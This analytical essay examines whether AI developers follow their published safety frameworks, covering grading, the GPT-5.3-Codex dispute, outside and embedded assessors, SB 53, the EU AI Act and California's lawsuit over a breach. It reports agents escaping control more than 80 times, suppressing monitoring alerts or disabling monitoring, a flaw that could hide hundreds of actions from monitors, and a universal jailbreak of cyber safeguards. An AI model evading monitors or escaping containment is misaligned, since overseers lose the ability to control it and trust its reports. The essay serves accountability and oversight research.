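A total score is poor at showing how important a change is. Suppose SaferAI lowered Anthropic's mark for halting development from 50% to 0% because of version 3.0. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the company's total would fall by less than one percentage point. But many of the other provisions got their force from the pause commitment, since a threshold matters less if the company doesn't have to pause when a model crosses it. A panel can take this into account, although the rise in Anthropic's grade suggests that averaging may hide it again.

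SaferAI also grades frameworks on whether they describe a process, not on how good the process is. A company could get a high mark for a precise threshold that was far too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the expertise to find problems. Outsiders can sometimes judge a threshold from the text, but they need evidence from inside the company to judge an auditor or a safeguard.

Graders have to take the text at face value, so a company that is cautious in practice but writes little down will score badly, and one that ignores its own detailed promises will score well. xAI, for example, got credit for promising to publish information about its models' risks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card.

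## Checking whether developers keep to their frameworks

Most of what the frameworks require happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot see it. Anyone could notice that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, because the card was supposed to be public. But an outsider who reads that OpenAI monitors its agents cannot tell when the monitors are off, as they were during a run before the Hugging Face breach.

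Adherence to a framework is separate from the framework's quality, which graders try to measure. Suppose one company promises to test its models once a year and does so, while another promises a month of testing before any employee uses a new model but stops after three weeks. The second company has broken its promise, yet its models have had far more testing. A checker who only counted violations would prefer the first company, and would give every developer a reason to promise less.

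The people who might check whether a developer keeps to its framework have very different access. Watchdog groups work from published documents. Government testers and invited reviewers see models or unpublished reports, on terms the company has agreed to. Employees see the most, but may risk their jobs by talking. A state attorney general can issue subpoenas, though California's attorney general says OpenAI has provided very little in response to his.

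### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard required by that rating. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also said OpenAI may have violated SB 53, the California law that since January has required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

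The dispute is over the "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment" (Fortune, 2026), which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring these safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity, as Codex was. OpenAI wrote in Codex's system card that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it judged Codex to lack.

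OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and says it used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's framework separately requires a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a model that can hack but fails at long tasks is less likely to escape unnoticed. But a company that wants the purpose to override the wording can change the wording before it releases the model.

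OpenAI's evidence was also weak even under the company's own interpretation of its framework. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot show that Codex lacks autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

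OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the rating anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but assumed that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

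The system card's introduction also says that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* highlights this sentence, which a reader could easily take to mean that all of the safeguards were activated. The wording could matter legally because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance as well as breaches of the framework.

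Even if the wording were settled, an investigator would still need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using Codex and which protections were running at the time, because the rule concerns internal use. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding on the claim since.

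In July, Fortune reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time because of the Hugging Face breach. This case differs somewhat from the earlier one because the breach happened during a test, while the disputed rule covers large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have followed the rule in February and still left that test unmonitored, which would be a weakness in the framework rather than a violation of it.

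### Late tests and unclear rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reported several breaches of its first policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, equivalent to a sixfold scaleup. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

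The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic says its staff used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter deadline encouraged rushed work. That is a reasonable argument, but a round of tests that would have been nearly three months late under the old rule could now count as on time, and anyone who tracked only adherence would record that as an improvement.

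Anthropic and OpenAI each found an ambiguity in their own rules and resolved it themselves. Anthropic did so in a review of its past conduct, then promised to clarify unclear passages before they caused trouble. OpenAI did so in the document published with the release, so the public learned of the interpretation and the decision that depended on it at the same time.

The Midas Project sees a consistent pattern of companies failing to keep commitments that get in the way of shipping a model. Its evidence comes from Watchtower, its dashboard of changes to safety policies and violations of them. Watchtower can document broken commitments but can't show how often companies keep them, because a company that quietly delays a model to finish its tests does not create an entry.

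### Checks inside the company

Employees are better placed than any watchdog to notice when a developer skips a safeguard. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and lets them choose who receives the report, with options including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer can go to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

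In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could matter more than the formal channel, because an employee who notices something odd is often unsure whether it breaks a rule. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board, but it only "may" tell anyone else, so the public might never hear of the result.

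How OpenAI organises its internal experts is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that at the end of July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and a day later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its account, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

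The two sides disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about the facts. Both say that senior staff now lead separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these leaders, along with one for AI self-improvement, report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now oversees all the areas together, but OpenAI could answer that Jain does.

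The reorganisation does not by itself break any promise in the framework's approval process, since the Safety Advisory Group can still receive its reports. But it may make some dangers easier to miss, and someone still has to be responsible for those that arise from a combination of capabilities. The Codex dispute, for example, was about hacking combined with long-range autonomy, and autonomy is not one of the three areas for which OpenAI named a leader.

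### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic requires the people who review its Risk Reports to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic adds that a reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

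Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly on the quality of its reasoning, any claims they dispute, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish, and they can complain about how the company treated them.

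Reviewers normally get the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. It reaches them within a week after the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so a critical review could appear more than a month after the decision it criticises. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and says it may require this later.

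A review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model over the automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. One executive would find it hard to block that finding, because the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each make it, and the 200 or more employees who see the full text can object if none of them do.

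The other half depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models. In November the company said that it had met the threshold but that its newest model probably had not. If it takes the same view in its next Risk Report, it could redact the report heavily without having to commission a review. According to a footnote, the policy's summary table adds no commitments, although the table seems to require outside review at this threshold regardless of redactions.

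METR has published reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's reports. It had access to private figures, so it could work out how close Anthropic was to the threshold in July. The public report gave only a rating of "low".

These reviews concern the quality of an argument about risk. Separately, about once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could establish that a Risk Report appeared on time and that the right people approved it, but not whether they should have approved it. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, so outsiders may not learn that the company failed the check.

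### From outside tests to embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other subjects. The version these testers examine may differ from the product that customers get.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so nobody independent had confirmed that the new safeguards worked. In November, SecureBio was able to examine GPT-6.2 Astra a second time before its release, so this gap is avoidable.

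Embedded assessors can check more because they work inside the company and can examine its systems. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them, and the company's devices never left the building.

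The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. No test of a finished model would have revealed this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

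On November 16, OpenAI announced the first phase of a programme with four assessors. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods |
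| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge, which is an improvement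 on the summer pilot.

The rule for conversations with employees is stricter: Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team had disabled a monitor for a week, and OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't verify it from the logs, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but not what the engineer said.

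Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

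For adherence, a bigger omission is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. An assessor could find that OpenAI's tests for deception are excellent without learning whether OpenAI ran them before a particular release.

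Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can still make the models safer. Goodfire's refusal to sell counts in its favour, but it would be a doubtful choice under Anthropic's rule against reviewers who depend on the companies they review.

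Some former employees consider the arrangement inadequate. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, and they see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

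Anthropic pledged such a programme before OpenAI did, and the same tests apply to it: whether assessors choose the questions, read internal messages and publish unwelcome answers. Under Anthropic's published rules for reviewing Risk Reports, reviewers already have more freedom to publish than Apollo has.

### What the law requires

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and risks from internal use. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

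The law largely lets companies decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a developer can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The Codex dispute shows that even this can be hard to enforce when the plan is unclear. A similar complaint might be harder to bring now, because the detailed list of safeguards is in OpenAI's voluntary framework, not the legal one it published in May.

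The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can follow the EU's code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, a developer gives its framework to the EU's AI Office, reports to the office on each model, and proceeds only if the developer judges the risks acceptable. The developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, which receives more information than the public does.

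New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in California or New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. An American fine would matter to a company of that size mainly as a public finding that it had broken its commitments.

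#### Lowering standards because of a rival

SB 53 allows a developer to lower its standards in response to a competitor's lower ones. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a safeguard and explain why up to a month later.

A developer with a competitor clause in its legal framework may not need to rewrite the framework before using the clause, because using it is part of following the framework. The developer would still have to meet the clause's conditions. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are in their voluntary policies. If OpenAI loosened a safeguard without the public acknowledgement it has promised, a regulator would first have to show that the voluntary promise was legally binding, or that OpenAI had misled people about it.

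In Europe, citing a reckless rival might support a developer's argument, but the developer would still have to conclude that the risk from its own model was acceptable and defend that conclusion to the AI Office.

### Enforcement so far

The largest public case began on November 16, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case does not appear to depend on the new framework laws.

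Bonta nevertheless alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the breach "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. If a court agrees that the company's assurances were deceptive, other developers could face liability for what they say about their safeguards, even in documents that no framework law covers.

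According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone does not measure how often OpenAI broke its framework, because an agent can escape even when staff follow every rule. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disputed Codex safeguards were supposed to catch similar behaviour.

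Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement to CBS News that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on either side's claims.

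Other states have asked questions without suing over the breach. In August, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Even subpoenas can give officials only limited access. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Until a court resolves this, the state has only a partial record of the 80 incidents, and a watchdog without subpoena power has even less.
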